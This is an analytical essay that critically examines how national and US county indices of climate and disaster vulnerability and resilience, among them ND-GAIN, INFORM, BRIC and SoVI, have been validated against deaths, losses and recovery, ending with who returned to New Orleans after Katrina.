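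1 / V = (Σ αᵢAᵢ^(1 − γ))^(1 / (1 − γ))

V is vulnerability, each A is the strength of one determinant, and each α is that determinant's weight. The parameter γ measures how hard it is for one determinant to make up for weakness in another. At γ = 0 the determinants add up, so money can replace education at a constant rate. As γ rises, the weakest determinant counts for more, and at γ = 1 or above, a country that lacks any one determinant is infinitely vulnerable. If γ is infinite, only the weakest determinant matters.

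Tol and Yohe illustrate this with five equally weighted determinants. One imaginary country scores 1 on all five, and another scores 0.02, 0.51, 1, 1.49 and 1.98, which also averages 1:

| γ | Vulnerability, balanced country | Vulnerability, unbalanced country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 22.39 |

They then estimated γ from national data for six outcomes:

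| Outcome | Countries | Estimated γ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected by natural disasters | 68 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Infant mortality | 49 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Sanitation | 66 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Nutrition | 50 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Life expectancy | 53 | −0.27 | 0.30 |
| Drinking water treatment | 45 | −0.48 | 0.51 |

For disasters, the weakest determinant matters a great deal, though others can compensate for it with increasing difficulty. Infant mortality shows a milder version of the same pattern. The other four estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero, so plain addition fits them. Tol and Yohe count drinking water as qualified support for their hypothesis, which is odd because its estimate is negative, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

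The test also provides little evidence about the original eight determinants. Tol and Yohe started with 34 candidate statistics, and 24 had no significant effect. Their formula for disasters contains only income, university enrolment and "uncertainty avoidance", a cultural measure of how uncomfortable people are with ambiguity. Other things being equal, countries with higher university enrolment had *more* people affected. These three variables are hard to see as links in a chain. Tol and Yohe reply that they had only proxies, and that the hypothesis may still hold for specific hazards at a local level.

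Different statistics predicted different outcomes, and they concluded that there is "no such thing as a general adaptive capacity". This is a problem for any index that gives a country a single overall score.

### Which statistics went with disaster deaths

To find indicators, Adger, Brooks and their team started with the outcome, deaths from climate-related disasters such as floods, storms and droughts. They used the international disaster database EM-DAT to total these deaths for each country in the 1980s and again in the 1990s. A decade is long enough for most countries to experience some disasters, but short enough that their societies usually don't change completely.

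They correlated these deaths with 44 statistics on the economy, health, education, infrastructure, governance, geography, farming, ecosystems and technology. To see whether a correlation could be luck, they shuffled the data many times and counted how often the shuffled data produced one at least as strong. Eleven statistics passed their threshold of 10%:

| Statistic | Correlation with deaths | Chance in shuffled data | Cases |
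|---|---|---|---|
| Access to sanitation | −0.39 | 0.01% | 67 |
| Literacy, ages 15–24 | −0.35 | 0.01% | 116 |
| Maternal mortality | 0.33 | 0.5% | 109 |
| Literacy, over 15 | −0.24 | 1.1% | 221 |
| Calories per person | −0.18 | 3% | 267 |
| Voice and accountability | −0.36 | 3.8% | 70 |
| Civil liberties | 0.17 | 5.1% | 303 |
| Political rights | 0.15 | 7.6% | 303 |
| Life expectancy | −0.21 | 7.7% | 148 |
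| Government effectiveness | −0.29 | 9.5% | 53 |
| Female literacy relative to male | −0.20 | 9.7% | 115 |

Brooks, Adger and Kelly (2005), in *The determinants of vulnerability and adaptive capacity at the national level*, developed this work and also reported 11 key indicators. They used a focus group of experts to check the indicators and test how different sets of weights changed the results. They associated adaptive capacity mainly with governance, civil and political rights, and literacy. The most vulnerable countries were in sub-Saharan Africa or had recently been at war.

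There are good reasons to expect this. Corrupt or weak governments neglect housing and sanitation, ask for foreign help too late, and may send aid to the wrong people. Where governments are accountable, voters can remove those that handle a disaster badly. People who can read have better access to warnings and information about government assistance. But Adger and colleagues were cautious about democracy, because elected governments may prefer popular short-term policies and insurance can encourage people to settle in dangerous places. They doubted that a democracy would have built Libya's Great Manmade River, which gave people on the coast more fresh water but is probably unsustainable.

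The conclusion is stronger than the statistical evidence supports. With 44 candidate indicators and a 10% significance threshold, about four would pass by chance alone. Dividing the threshold by 44 to correct for this leaves only sanitation and youth literacy, though the correction is harsh because many of the indicators overlap. The strongest correlation, −0.39, accounts for only about 15% of the variation in deaths.

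According to the technical report's summary, capacity depends more on social infrastructure and accountable institutions than on economic activity. But the correlation for GDP per person, which failed the test, was almost as strong (−0.14) as the one for political rights, which passed (0.15). Voice and accountability had a much stronger correlation than GDP, but with data for only 70 cases instead of 272. Each statistic was also tested separately, so the correlations can't show whether literacy saves lives or just tends to be higher in countries that can afford flood defenses.

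Even the direction of two results is uncertain. Freedom House, which supplied the scores for civil liberties and political rights, gives freer countries lower numbers. On that scale, a positive correlation means more deaths in less free countries, as one would expect. But Adger and colleagues called a positive correlation for civil liberties on small islands unexpected, so they may have reversed the scale.

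### What death counts leave out

Deaths depend on luck as well as vulnerability, so the team also compared small island states, which face similar windstorms. In 45 cases from the 1980s and 1990s, islands with more frequent storms for their size did not have more deaths (the correlation was −0.03). Social conditions could therefore help explain the differences in deaths, but the test gave little support to the global list. Only four of the eleven statistics passed for at least one group of islands, and three of those results came from fewer than ten data points. Rural population, farm employment and forest cover gave more reliable results. Forests may protect coasts from storm surges.

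Deaths are also a small part of the harm disasters do. Counting only deaths leaves out injuries, lost homes and farmers who survive a drought by selling their animals. INFORM's *Methodology* notes that disasters kill, injure and displace people mainly in developing countries, while the economic costs are concentrated in industrialized ones. An index that predicts deaths well could therefore be a poor predictor of financial losses.

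Another weakness is that most of the governance scores were from 1998, after most of the deaths they were supposed to explain. Adger and colleagues thought this would make governance look less important than it was. It could also do the opposite, because a disaster can damage a country's government and schools.

A country can also have few disaster deaths without having adapted. Adger and colleagues distinguish coping, which gets people through a storm, from adaptation, which changes how they live before the next one. For example, a country can cope with floods by evacuating a floodplain every few years while it keeps building houses there.

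Adger and Vincent see a paradox in any such test. Researchers need indicators because they can't observe vulnerability directly, but choosing indicators by their correlation with deaths treats deaths as if they were a direct measure of vulnerability. The alternative is to choose indicators from theory, as Adger and Vincent did for an index of African countries' vulnerability to changes in water supply.

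Choosing indicators from theory also has problems. One team that did this assumed that a trade deficit makes a country vulnerable, but admitted that the United States has the largest deficit in the world. They were also surprised that Djibouti ranked as the least vulnerable of the 49 countries. Without an outcome to compare the index with, nobody could tell whether Djibouti was unusual or the index was wrong.

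### How ND-GAIN works

The Notre Dame Global Adaptation Initiative (ND-GAIN) scores countries on their vulnerability to climate change and their readiness to use investment for adaptation. *Country Index Technical Report* (Chen, Noble and colleagues, 2024) describes 45 indicators, 36 for vulnerability and 9 for readiness, and ND-GAIN's *Methodology* still gives the same numbers.

The vulnerability indicators cover food, water, health, ecosystem services, human habitat and infrastructure. Each sector has two indicators of exposure, two of sensitivity and two of adaptive capacity. For water, the exposure indicators are projected changes in runoff and groundwater. The sensitivity indicators are the share of a country's fresh water that it withdraws and the share that comes from abroad. The adaptive capacity indicators are access to reliable drinking water and the capacity of dams.

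ND-GAIN converts every indicator to a scale from 0 to 1 by measuring its distance from a reference point, usually the best possible value. For drinking water this is 100% access. If the baseline range ran from 20% to 100%, a country where 80% of people had access would get a vulnerability of (100 − 80) / (100 − 20), or 0.25. ND-GAIN averages the six indicators within each sector, then averages the sectors. It does the same for readiness, which has economic, governance and social components. The final score is:

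ND-GAIN score = (readiness − vulnerability + 1) × 50

A country with a readiness of 0.60 and a vulnerability of 0.35 scores (0.60 − 0.35 + 1) × 50, or 62.5. A country with a readiness of 0.85 and a vulnerability of 0.60 gets the same score, although it is much more vulnerable. ND-GAIN therefore also plots the two numbers against each other, which is more informative than the ranking.

ND-GAIN's averaging gives its indicators very unequal weights. Economic readiness has only one indicator, the World Bank's Doing Business data on how easy it is to run a company. This indicator makes up a third of readiness and can move the final score by 16.7 points. Each vulnerability indicator can move it by only 1.4 points, so all twelve indicators of adaptive capacity together count as much as Doing Business alone.

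The World Bank discontinued Doing Business in 2021 after finding irregularities in its data, but ND-GAIN's 2024 technical report still lists it as a source. When recent data are missing, ND-GAIN's rule is to repeat the last available value. If it has followed this rule, a third of each country's readiness score no longer changes with conditions in that country.

The adaptive capacity indicators also measure capacity narrowly. Besides drinking water and dams, they cover medical staff, sanitation, paved roads, electricity, child malnutrition, and fertilizer and tractor use. Disaster preparedness comes closest to measuring what a government does with its resources. None of the twelve measures whether a country changes its policies after they fail.

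Chen and colleagues deliberately excluded GDP per person because poor countries already score badly on many other indicators, and including it would penalize them twice. They also excluded losses from recent disasters so that researchers could use these losses to test the index. This second exclusion was a good decision, since an index that includes past disasters has an unfair advantage in predicting similar ones.

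### How INFORM Risk works

INFORM Risk, an index by the European Commission and humanitarian organizations, estimates each country's risk of a humanitarian crisis. The 2024 edition covered 191 countries and used 74 indicators (Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, 2024, *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*). INFORM released its latest data in mid-2026.

The index has three dimensions, each scored from 0 to 10, with higher numbers for greater risk. *Hazard and exposure* covers natural dangers and human conflict. *Vulnerability* covers poverty and groups such as refugees, and *lack of coping capacity* covers institutions and infrastructure. INFORM combines them with a geometric mean:

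risk = (hazard and exposure × vulnerability × lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

A country with scores of 6, 5 and 4 has a risk of 120^(1/3), or 4.9. Halving the score for any one dimension lowers the risk by about 21%. If any score is zero, the risk is zero. According to INFORM, cyclones pose no risk where none occur, where nobody lives in their path, or where people are fully protected.

This is almost the opposite of the weakest-link hypothesis, because one great strength can offset two weaknesses. A country with scores of 9, 5 and 1 has the same average as one with 5 on all three, but its risk is 3.6 instead of 5. On a scale where high numbers are bad, a geometric mean gives the unbalanced country the better score, although the auditors write that it favors balanced countries.

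*Within* a dimension, INFORM often does the reverse and gives worse scores more weight. It flips the scores, takes their geometric mean and flips the result back. In simplified form, scores of 9 and 1 become 1 and 9, whose geometric mean is 3, which flips back to 7. Both choices are defensible, since a country without hazards is safe and a country with good hospitals but no emergency plans may not be. But both build a lot of theory into the formula before any data are entered.

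In the 2026 edition, the Philippines scored 5.3 and ranked 46th of 191 countries, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines lands 46th in crisis preparedness rankings* (2026). The headline is misleading because the ranking measures risk, and a country with many typhoons can rank high even if it prepares for them well. Only the score for lack of coping capacity relates to preparedness.

### Do the indices measure more than income?

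Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ND-GAIN correlates highly with a country's economic status, even though GDP is not one of its indicators. INFORM's measure of lack of coping capacity is also related to GDP, according to data.europa.eu, the European Union's data portal. Some correlation is expected, because rich countries usually have better hospitals and roads. ND-GAIN offers a version adjusted for GDP per person, which is more useful for finding countries that do better than their wealth would suggest.

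ND-GAIN's adaptive capacity scores and INFORM's coping capacity scores were closely correlated across countries in 2020, at 0.91. This is limited evidence that either one measures capacity accurately, because both draw on similar international statistics. Eleven general development statistics, such as schooling, poverty and access to electricity, reproduce INFORM's coping scores with a correlation of 0.93.

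Indices that agree across the whole world can also rank similar countries differently. The University of Texas at Austin compared ND-GAIN with another index, the WorldRiskIndex, for a handful of Pacific countries. Fiji came first in one and fourth in the other. Micronesia came sixth out of seven in ND-GAIN but second out of eight in the WorldRiskIndex. Missing data and different definitions of vulnerability probably contributed to these differences. Almost any development index can distinguish Norway from Niger, but a donor choosing between Fiji and Micronesia needs one that can distinguish similar countries.

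Lagüera González and Smallenbroek audited INFORM and found its scores and risk classes robust to changes in the weights, the aggregation formulas and the treatment of missing data, though they recommended small changes to make some parts more coherent. The auditors work for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which also develops the index, but they explain their methods openly. They also caution that statistical soundness is necessary but not sufficient for a good index. Changing the weights may make little difference because most of the indicators rise and fall with general development.

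The IPCC's 2022 report provides some evidence that such scores are related to deaths. It sorted regions by vulnerability, using INFORM and the WorldRiskIndex, and found that mortality from floods, droughts and storms between 2010 and 2020 was 15 times higher in highly vulnerable regions than in those with very low vulnerability. However, INFORM counts people recently affected by disasters among its vulnerable groups, so the score and the outcome are not fully independent. Sorting the same regions by income might also have produced a large difference.

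A stricter test would compare two forecasts of deaths, one from income and hazards alone and one that also includes the index. If the second is no better, the index's other indicators add nothing to the forecast. ND-GAIN has scores from 1995 onward, so researchers could use its 2000 scores to forecast deaths over the next twenty years. They could repeat the test with economic losses, as researchers have already done with other indices for US counties. Testing whether the index predicts adaptation would be harder, because someone would first have to count the sea walls, crop changes and relocations that had reduced the danger.

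### A pandemic as a test

The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually clear test of national health indices because the same new disease reached nearly every country in 2020. The *Global Health Security Index*, published in October 2019, had scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second. Both later reported very high numbers of COVID-19 deaths, and early studies found that countries with higher scores had no fewer deaths, or even more.

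Some of this was due to the death figures rather than the index. Suppose COVID-19 kills 200 of every 100,000 people in each of two countries, and one records 90% of these deaths and the other 20%. The first will report 180 deaths per 100,000 and the second 40, so the country with the better health statistics appears to have done worse. Rich countries also have older populations, and the disease was far more dangerous to old people.

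Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*, tried to correct for both. They used estimates of excess deaths, the deaths above the number expected in normal years, which include deaths not recorded as COVID-19. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if each of its age groups had died at the same rate as in a reference country. A country with 150 excess deaths instead of 100 would have a ratio of 1.5. After this adjustment, countries with higher index scores had lower ratios, even after accounting for income.

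This is stronger evidence of criterion validity than either ND-GAIN or INFORM has, because the scores came before the outcome and the test took income into account. But several members of the team had helped produce the index, and the result did not hold with excess death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. An earlier study of 177 countries, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), also adjusted for age and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Trust in government and in other people was more closely associated with lower infection rates.

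The index's developers responded to the early criticism by saying that it measures capacities, which help only if leaders use them. Adger and Vincent had made the same point about climate adaptation fifteen years before. This explanation fairly describes what happened in some countries, but it makes the index harder to refute, because the developers can attribute any bad outcome in a high-scoring country to poor use of its capacities. They could avoid this by stating in advance which signs of poor leadership would lead them to expect a bad outcome despite a high score.

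## US counties: resilience indices against losses and recovery

US counties are easier to compare than countries because the same census counts their residents and the same federal agencies record their disasters. Researchers have scored counties with several resilience indices and checked the scores against later storms and floods. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) also uses one index, the Baseline Resilience Indicators for Communities (BRIC), in its National Risk Index, a planning tool.

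### How BRIC and SoVI turn statistics into a score

*Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters* (Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues, 2017) describes the original BRIC of 2010, which combined 36 statistics in five categories: social, economic, institutional, infrastructure and community. The statistics covered health insurance, dependence on a single industry, flood insurance, medical capacity and civic involvement, among other things. BRIC's developers put each statistic on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged the statistics within each category and added the five averages, so a county could score from 0 to 5. The current version has a sixth category for the environment, according to *Community resilience and stroke outcomes in older adults*.

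The Social Vulnerability Index (SoVI) measures roughly the opposite of resilience, a population's potential for loss because of conditions such as poverty, age and housing. In *How Valid Are Social Vulnerability Models?*, Rufat, Tate and colleagues (2019) computed it for neighborhoods in New York and New Jersey. They converted 27 variables to *z-scores*, which give each value's distance from the average in standard deviations. They then used principal component analysis to condense these into eight components and added up each neighborhood's scores on the eight. All eight count equally in the sum, although the first, socioeconomic status, accounted for 27.8% of the variation between neighborhoods and the last, the cost of renting, for 3.7%.

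Both indices are relative, so a county's score depends on which other counties are in the sample. Here are two invented counties and one statistic, the share of residents with health insurance:

| County | Insured | Score in a region where shares range from 70% to 90% | Score in a country where shares range from 70% to 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 82% | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| K | 90% | 1.00 | 0.71 |

County K's score falls from perfect to fairly good although nothing about the county has changed. If the insured share then rose by two percentage points in every county, all the scores would stay the same despite the improvement.

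This can make real indices seem to conflict. The 2010 BRIC compared southeastern counties only with one another. The Resilience Capacity Index (RCI) compares metropolitan areas across the country, and most southeastern cities rank in its bottom half.

### Five indices and 67,000 county-events

Bakkensen and colleagues used disasters in ten southeastern states from 2000 to 2012 to test five indices: BRIC, SoVI, the RCI, the Community Disaster Resilience Index (CDRI) and the Centers for Disease Control's Social Vulnerability Index (SVI). The CDRI covers counties on or near the Gulf Coast and has 75 indicators, while the RCI has 12. The SVI adds up a place's percentile ranks on 15 census variables.

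All five indices include education, and they share many other statistics, but their scores often disagree. BRIC's correlation with the CDRI was 0.81, but only 0.28 with the RCI. Depending on the index, the county that contains Tampa scores as more resilient than its suburban and rural neighbors, less resilient or about the same.

The team collected more than 67,000 *county-events*, each of which is one event in one county. Together they caused more than $170 billion in property losses and 3,394 deaths. The team also counted 7,625 federal disaster declarations, which make a county eligible for aid. For losses, they estimated this equation separately for each index:

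ln(loss) = β₀ + β₁ × index + β₂ × ln(property at risk) + β₃ × ln(strength of event) + β₄ × ln(frequency of disasters) + error

ln is the natural logarithm. The team estimated the property at risk from population and income. β₁ shows how losses change with the index, with the other quantities held constant. It should be negative for a resilience index and positive for a vulnerability index. The equations for deaths and declarations were similar, but used population density instead of property at risk and left out the strength of the event.

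The last column of the table converts the published results into the difference in losses between an average county and one that scores one standard deviation higher:

| Index | Measures | Losses | Deaths | Declarations | Difference in losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIC | Resilience | Reversed | No clear link | Reversed | +9% |
| CDRI | Resilience | As expected | As expected | No clear link | −15% |
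| RCI | Resilience | As expected | As expected | No clear link | −6% |
| SoVI | Vulnerability | As expected | No clear link | As expected | +17% |
| SVI | Vulnerability | As expected | As expected (weak) | Reversed (weak) | +10% |

The two weak results passed only a 10% significance threshold. The percentages come from different sets of counties, so they can't show which index is best.

Four indices matched losses as predicted, and three matched deaths. According to the paper's abstract, two matched declarations, but the detailed results support this only for SoVI. The CDRI's result also had the predicted sign but was indistinguishable from zero.

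Even for losses, the scores would be of limited use for forecasting. The equations accounted for only 4–10% of the variation in losses, even with the storm's strength and the property in its path included.

### What the regressions leave out

The results for losses probably provide little evidence about hurricanes, and a county that loses little in hailstorms may still be badly prepared for one. The equation requires a measure of each event's strength, and the weather database included one for events such as flash floods, hail, thunderstorms, high winds and tornadoes. The regressions with the widest coverage used 41,916 of the 67,183 county-events.

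The data on deaths include only events that killed at least one person, so the test shows whether an index predicts the number of deaths in fatal events, not whether an event will be fatal. The CDRI's developers had found earlier that their index correctly predicted the number of deaths in floods but not the probability of a death.

The results may also look more certain than they are. Each county has a single score, which the larger regressions use for about 40 events on average. Forty hailstorms in one county provide much less evidence about the scores than forty spread across different counties. The paper reports robust standard errors but doesn't mention clustering them by county, the usual way to account for this.

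Another weakness is that the RCI uses data from 2009 and 2010, so most of the disasters came before the score that was supposed to predict them. Only 14 counties had scores on all five indices. When the team repeated the test on those counties, the RCI's result for losses reversed, and BRIC's stayed reversed.

Counties with higher BRIC resilience scores lost more, which is odd. This also surprised Bakkensen and colleagues, because BRIC is widely cited and its developers chose the variables carefully. BRIC tends to give high scores to urban and coastal counties, which have more to lose, but the equation already accounts at least roughly for property at risk, and removing that variable did not change the result.

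Part of the explanation could be that BRIC counts previous disaster experience as a strength. People who have been through several floods may well prepare better for the next one. But if a county has had many floods because it lies on a dangerous river, that experience is also a sign of more floods to come. The equation's measure of disaster frequency should correct for some of this, though it counts a hailstorm the same as a hurricane.

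### Hurricane Sandy

County scores are too coarse for many disasters. In the counties declared federal disaster areas after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, 73% of census tracts (roughly neighborhoods) had no flooding. Rufat and colleagues therefore compared flooded tracts in New York and New Jersey, controlling for water depth and for the tendency of neighboring tracts to resemble each other. Only about half of the eleven earlier tests they reviewed had controlled for the hazard's severity, and only one had controlled for resemblance between neighbors.

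They took four outcomes from FEMA's aid records: the share of residents who applied for aid, the share of renters who lost belongings, the share of homes with flood damage, and property losses relative to local house prices. They compared these with SoVI, the SVI and an index whose weights came from experts:

| Outcome | SoVI | Expert weights | SVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for aid | As expected | As expected | No clear link |
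| Affected renters | No clear link | As expected | Reversed |
| Damaged homes | As expected | As expected | Reversed |
| Property loss | No clear link | No clear link | Reversed |

Rufat and colleagues concluded that the indices explained applications best and property loss poorly. For SoVI, the measure of fit was 0.69 for applications and 0.32 for property loss, but these figures also reflect information from neighboring tracts. An ordinary regression using only SoVI and flood depth explained about 2% of the variation in applications and 3% in property loss. The two measures of fit aren't directly comparable, but the gap is so large that most of the 0.69 must come from applications clustering in certain areas, not from SoVI.

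Some variables also meant something different in New York than elsewhere. One SoVI component raises a tract's vulnerability score if many residents rent their homes and have no car. Manhattan scored high on this component, although many people there with good incomes rent and take the subway. The three components that accounted for the least variation had no significant link with any outcome, yet they made up three-eighths of the sum.

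A fourth model, which sorted tracts into five types instead of scoring each one, did best. The type with many older people, nursing home residents, mobile homes and vacant homes did worse on all four outcomes. The model accounted for 32% of the variation in applications even without information about neighboring tracts. But the type with high levels of nearly all the other signs of vulnerability, such as poverty, did clearly worse only on property loss. The model may therefore have identified places that Sandy hit hard, perhaps including beach towns with many retirees and holiday homes, more than vulnerability in general.

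### Need, or the ability to get help?

A disaster declaration is partly a political decision. A governor normally has to request one, and officials compare the damage with set thresholds. A county of cheap houses may fall short of a dollar threshold even if its residents lose most of what they own. A county with experienced staff may also document its damage faster.

A county one standard deviation above average on BRIC had about 32% more disaster declarations. This is a clear failure of the index if declarations measure harm, but it could count in BRIC's favor if they measure a government's ability to obtain help, because counties with strong institutions should then have more of them. The data can't distinguish between the two explanations. Bakkensen and colleagues considered declarations perhaps the least reliable of their three outcomes. SoVI's developers had earlier found that more vulnerable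 counties had slightly *fewer* declarations, the opposite of what the later regression found.

Applications for aid have a similar problem. Rufat and colleagues call them "hand-raising", since residents have to contact FEMA by phone, online or at a recovery center. The program focuses on urgent needs that insurance doesn't cover. Suppose two streets each have 100 flooded homes. On the first, 90 households have good insurance, and the other 10 apply. On the second, 80 households need help, but only 40 know how to apply. FEMA's records would show four times as much need on the second street, when it actually has eight times as much. If only 8 households on the second street managed to apply, it would appear to need less help than the first.

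Damage records also depend on applications. FEMA verifies a home's damage after the household applies and qualifies, so all four Sandy outcomes leave out people who never applied. *Measuring inequality in community resilience to natural disasters using large-scale mobility data*, on Hurricane Harvey, warns that such records may overrepresent homeowners and lower-income households. A survey that visited a random sample of flooded homes, whether or not the household had applied, would measure the bias.

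### Losing little and recovering quickly

Most of these outcomes describe the first blow, but resilience also includes what happens afterwards. Bakkensen and colleagues cite a definition that adds up a system's performance over the whole period, including recovery. By this definition, the length of the period can decide which of two places is more resilient. Suppose a flood permanently costs one county 5% of its jobs. Another county loses 20% in the first year, is still 10% short in the second and has fully recovered by the third. For every 100 jobs, the totals are:

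| | After 5 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| Small permanent loss | 25 job-years | 35 job-years |
| Large temporary loss | 30 job-years | 30 job-years |

The first county looks more resilient after five years but less resilient after seven. In a test that measured only the initial loss, it would always look more resilient.

In *A Validation of Metrics for Community Resilience to Natural Hazards and Disasters* (2015), Christopher Burton, one of BRIC's developers, tested his resilience index against more direct observations of recovery on the Mississippi coast after Hurricane Katrina. He visually ranked photographs from before and after the storm and compared the rankings with the index. Photographs don't depend on who applied for aid, but they can only show that someone rebuilt a house, not whether the previous residents could afford to return, which became a serious problem in New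 Orleans.

Burton had also studied damage to homes, in work that Rufat and colleagues summarize. After controlling for wind and flooding, he found that damage was linked to a factor combining race and poverty. The significance of some other factors depended on the size of the areas he compared. A rural factor was significant for census tracts and an urban one for the smaller block groups, so the results of even a careful test at one scale may not hold at another.

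Other researchers have measured recovery through signs of daily life. The SVI's developers mapped how many people restarted their mail service after Katrina. The pattern seemed to match their index, but they had too little data for a statistical test. The Harvey study tracked neighborhood activity using data on people's movements. At the end of the study, activity was still 20% below normal in the neighborhoods most vulnerable to flooding. Such data arrive quickly and include people who never contact FEMA, but movement in a neighborhood could come from construction workers rather than residents.

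Asking residents is less reliable. Cagney, Sterrett and colleagues (2016), in *Social Resources and Community Resilience in the Wake of Superstorm Sandy*, surveyed 1,009 people in twelve neighborhoods. Those in close-knit neighborhoods were more confident that their area would recover quickly from a future disaster. But the survey measured their confidence rather than actual recovery, and optimistic people may rate both their neighbors and the future more favorably.

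### Testing the indices on recovery

Researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, have tried to build a standard measure of recovery. In *Selecting longitudinal community outcomes for resilience indicator validation* (2025), Gu, Dillard and colleagues studied 995 counties that had only one disaster declaration in a seven-year period, from two years before the disaster to five years after. They sorted the counties into those that resisted the initial impact, those that declined and recovered, and those that did not recover. They selected population, employment, the eviction rate and life expectancy from 14 possible outcomes.

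In *Assessment of community resilience frameworks*, Gu, Dillard and Gerst (2025) tested several common resilience and vulnerability indices against population, employment and life expectancy in 1,716 counties with at least one declaration. They used structural equation modeling, which estimates something that can't be observed directly, such as resilience, from several measurable outcomes and tests how it relates to other variables. They modeled two parts of resilience separately, limiting the initial impact and recovering from it.

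More complex designs did not necessarily represent resilience better. Indices that sort indicators into categories and then combine the categories, as BRIC does, had some links with the outcomes that were unintended and hard to explain. A category linked to worse recovery would still add points to the total. The southeastern study also suggests that complexity is not essential, since the RCI's 12 indicators matched the same two outcomes as the CDRI's 75.

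This is a better test of resilience than comparing scores with damage, but it has two weaknesses. The team chose the outcomes partly because they expected them to be related to damage and to the counties' characteristics before the disaster. The indices are built from such characteristics, so this choice may make some indices look better than they are. The sample also includes only counties that received disaster declarations. If poorly organized counties are less likely to obtain one, the sample leaves out some of the places that recover worst.

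Better data on outcomes would not fix a poor choice of indicators. Gerst, Dillard and Loerzel (2025), in *Methodological recommendations for content validation of community resilience indicators*, reviewed 43 studies and found that a third used no expert judgment and only two followed a rigorous procedure for obtaining it. This seems like a missed opportunity, because the index with expert weights did better than SoVI and the SVI after Sandy.

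### Scoring communities before a flood

The Flood Resilience Measurement for Communities (FRMC) avoids several of these problems because its users score a community first and return if it floods. *Assessing Community Resilience* (Hochrainer-Stigler, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports on its use in more than 320 communities in 20 countries. Local teams collect surveys, interviews and statistics, then use written standards to grade 44 indicators as A (100 points), B (66), C (33) or D (0). They average the points for each of five kinds of capital. Because the standards are fixed, a community's score doesn't change when another community joins the sample.

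Floods later struck 66 of these communities, in seven countries, and teams returned to assess 29 variables. Three described the flood's severity, and the rest covered its effects and how well local systems, such as early warnings, had worked. Communities with higher scores before the flood suffered significantly less, even after adjustment for flood severity. Natural, physical and financial capital were associated with better results on most measures, while social capital mattered mainly for governance.

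This comes close to the test that most adaptive capacity research lacks. But the researchers who developed the tool also evaluated it, with funding from the Z Zurich Foundation, which supports the tool's use. The FRMC's users also do the post-flood assessments, mostly through group discussions and interviews. As with the experts who scored river basins, people who thought highly of a community the first time may judge it generously again. Many communities also received projects to reduce flood damage after their first assessment, so some of the scores may have been out of date when the floods came.

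Scores also correlated strongly with poverty and women's education. Hochrainer-Stigler and colleagues see this as evidence that the tool measures what it should. The correlations could equally mean that much of the score reflects wealth, as with the national indices.

Resilience scores were not significantly linked to deaths, although communities with more social and human capital had fewer injuries. The team suggests that only very high levels of capital may save lives, or that the tool fails to measure something important. Deaths may also have been too rare in 66 communities for a pattern to show. Elsewhere in the article, the team says that financial capital helps reduce deaths after floods, which is hard to reconcile with this result. Assessors who haven't seen the earlier scores could record the damage and deaths after future floods, which would at least keep a good first impression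 from influencing the second assessment.

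## New Orleans after Katrina: resilience for whom?

When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans on August 29, 2005, levees broke, water covered 80% of the city and nearly everyone had to leave. A city can recover from such a disaster while many of its former residents do not, and Burton's photographs of the Mississippi coast could not show this difference.

Officials had some reason to call the recovery a success. International Business Times reported that the city had regained 84% of its population, and the state official in charge of rebuilding grants gave the grants much of the credit. The Southern Poverty Law Center (2023), a civil rights organization, pointed out that the 2020 census still found about 100,000 fewer people than the 484,674 counted in 2000. But the city was already shrinking before the storm, so the 2020 population was 79% of the 2000 count and about 85% of the 455,046 people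 the Census Bureau estimated just before Katrina.

Other citywide measures were mixed too. Ten years after the storm, the metropolitan area still had fewer jobs than before it. But flood protection was much better, because the Army Corps of Engineers had spent about $14 billion on levees, floodwalls and pumps. These kept out Hurricane Ida's storm surge in 2021. The Corps designed the system for a surge with a 1% chance in any year. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one such surge is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%.

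None of these numbers shows who came back. In a hypothetical city, 60 households earn $20,000 a year and 40 earn $60,000, for an average of $36,000. If half of the poorer households never return after a flood, the average rises to about $43,000, although nobody earns more. The poverty rate also falls, so an index that counts poverty as vulnerability would give the city a better score because poor people had lost their homes.

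### Who came back

In *Race, socioeconomic status, and return migration to New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina* (2009), Fussell, Sastry and VanLandingham traced a random sample of the city's former residents in late 2006, wherever they were then living. The researchers measured social position by education because surveys of this kind record income poorly.

| Residents before the storm | Back in the city after about 14 months |
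|---|---|
| Black | 51% |
| White or other | 71% |
| Without a college degree | 52% |
| With a college degree | 71% |
| Home undamaged | 96% |
| Home damaged but habitable | 81% |
| Home uninhabitable | 54% |
| Home destroyed | 30% |

Residents who were not Black returned at 1.61 times the rate of Black residents with similar education, age and other characteristics. When the team also accounted for housing damage, the ratio fell to 1.07, and the team concluded that the racial gap had disappeared. But the sample had only 291 adults, and given the published error, the adjusted ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.8.

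Even if damage explains the whole gap, race may still have mattered. In the sample, 81% of Black residents had a damaged or destroyed home, compared with 47% of other residents. Fussell and colleagues attribute this partly to segregation, which had concentrated Black residents in lower-lying parts of the city.

A later survey followed residents for four to five years. *Racial Disparities in Residential Mobility and Long-term Population Displacement from New Orleans* (Rendall, Sastry and Reeder, 2017) compared where people lived after the storm with where they would probably have lived without it. Before Katrina, about one in four white adults left the metropolitan area in an ordinary five-year period, compared with fewer than one in ten Black adults. So if a quarter of each group had been gone five years after the storm, Katrina would have displaced hardly any white adults but more than 15%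 of Black adults.

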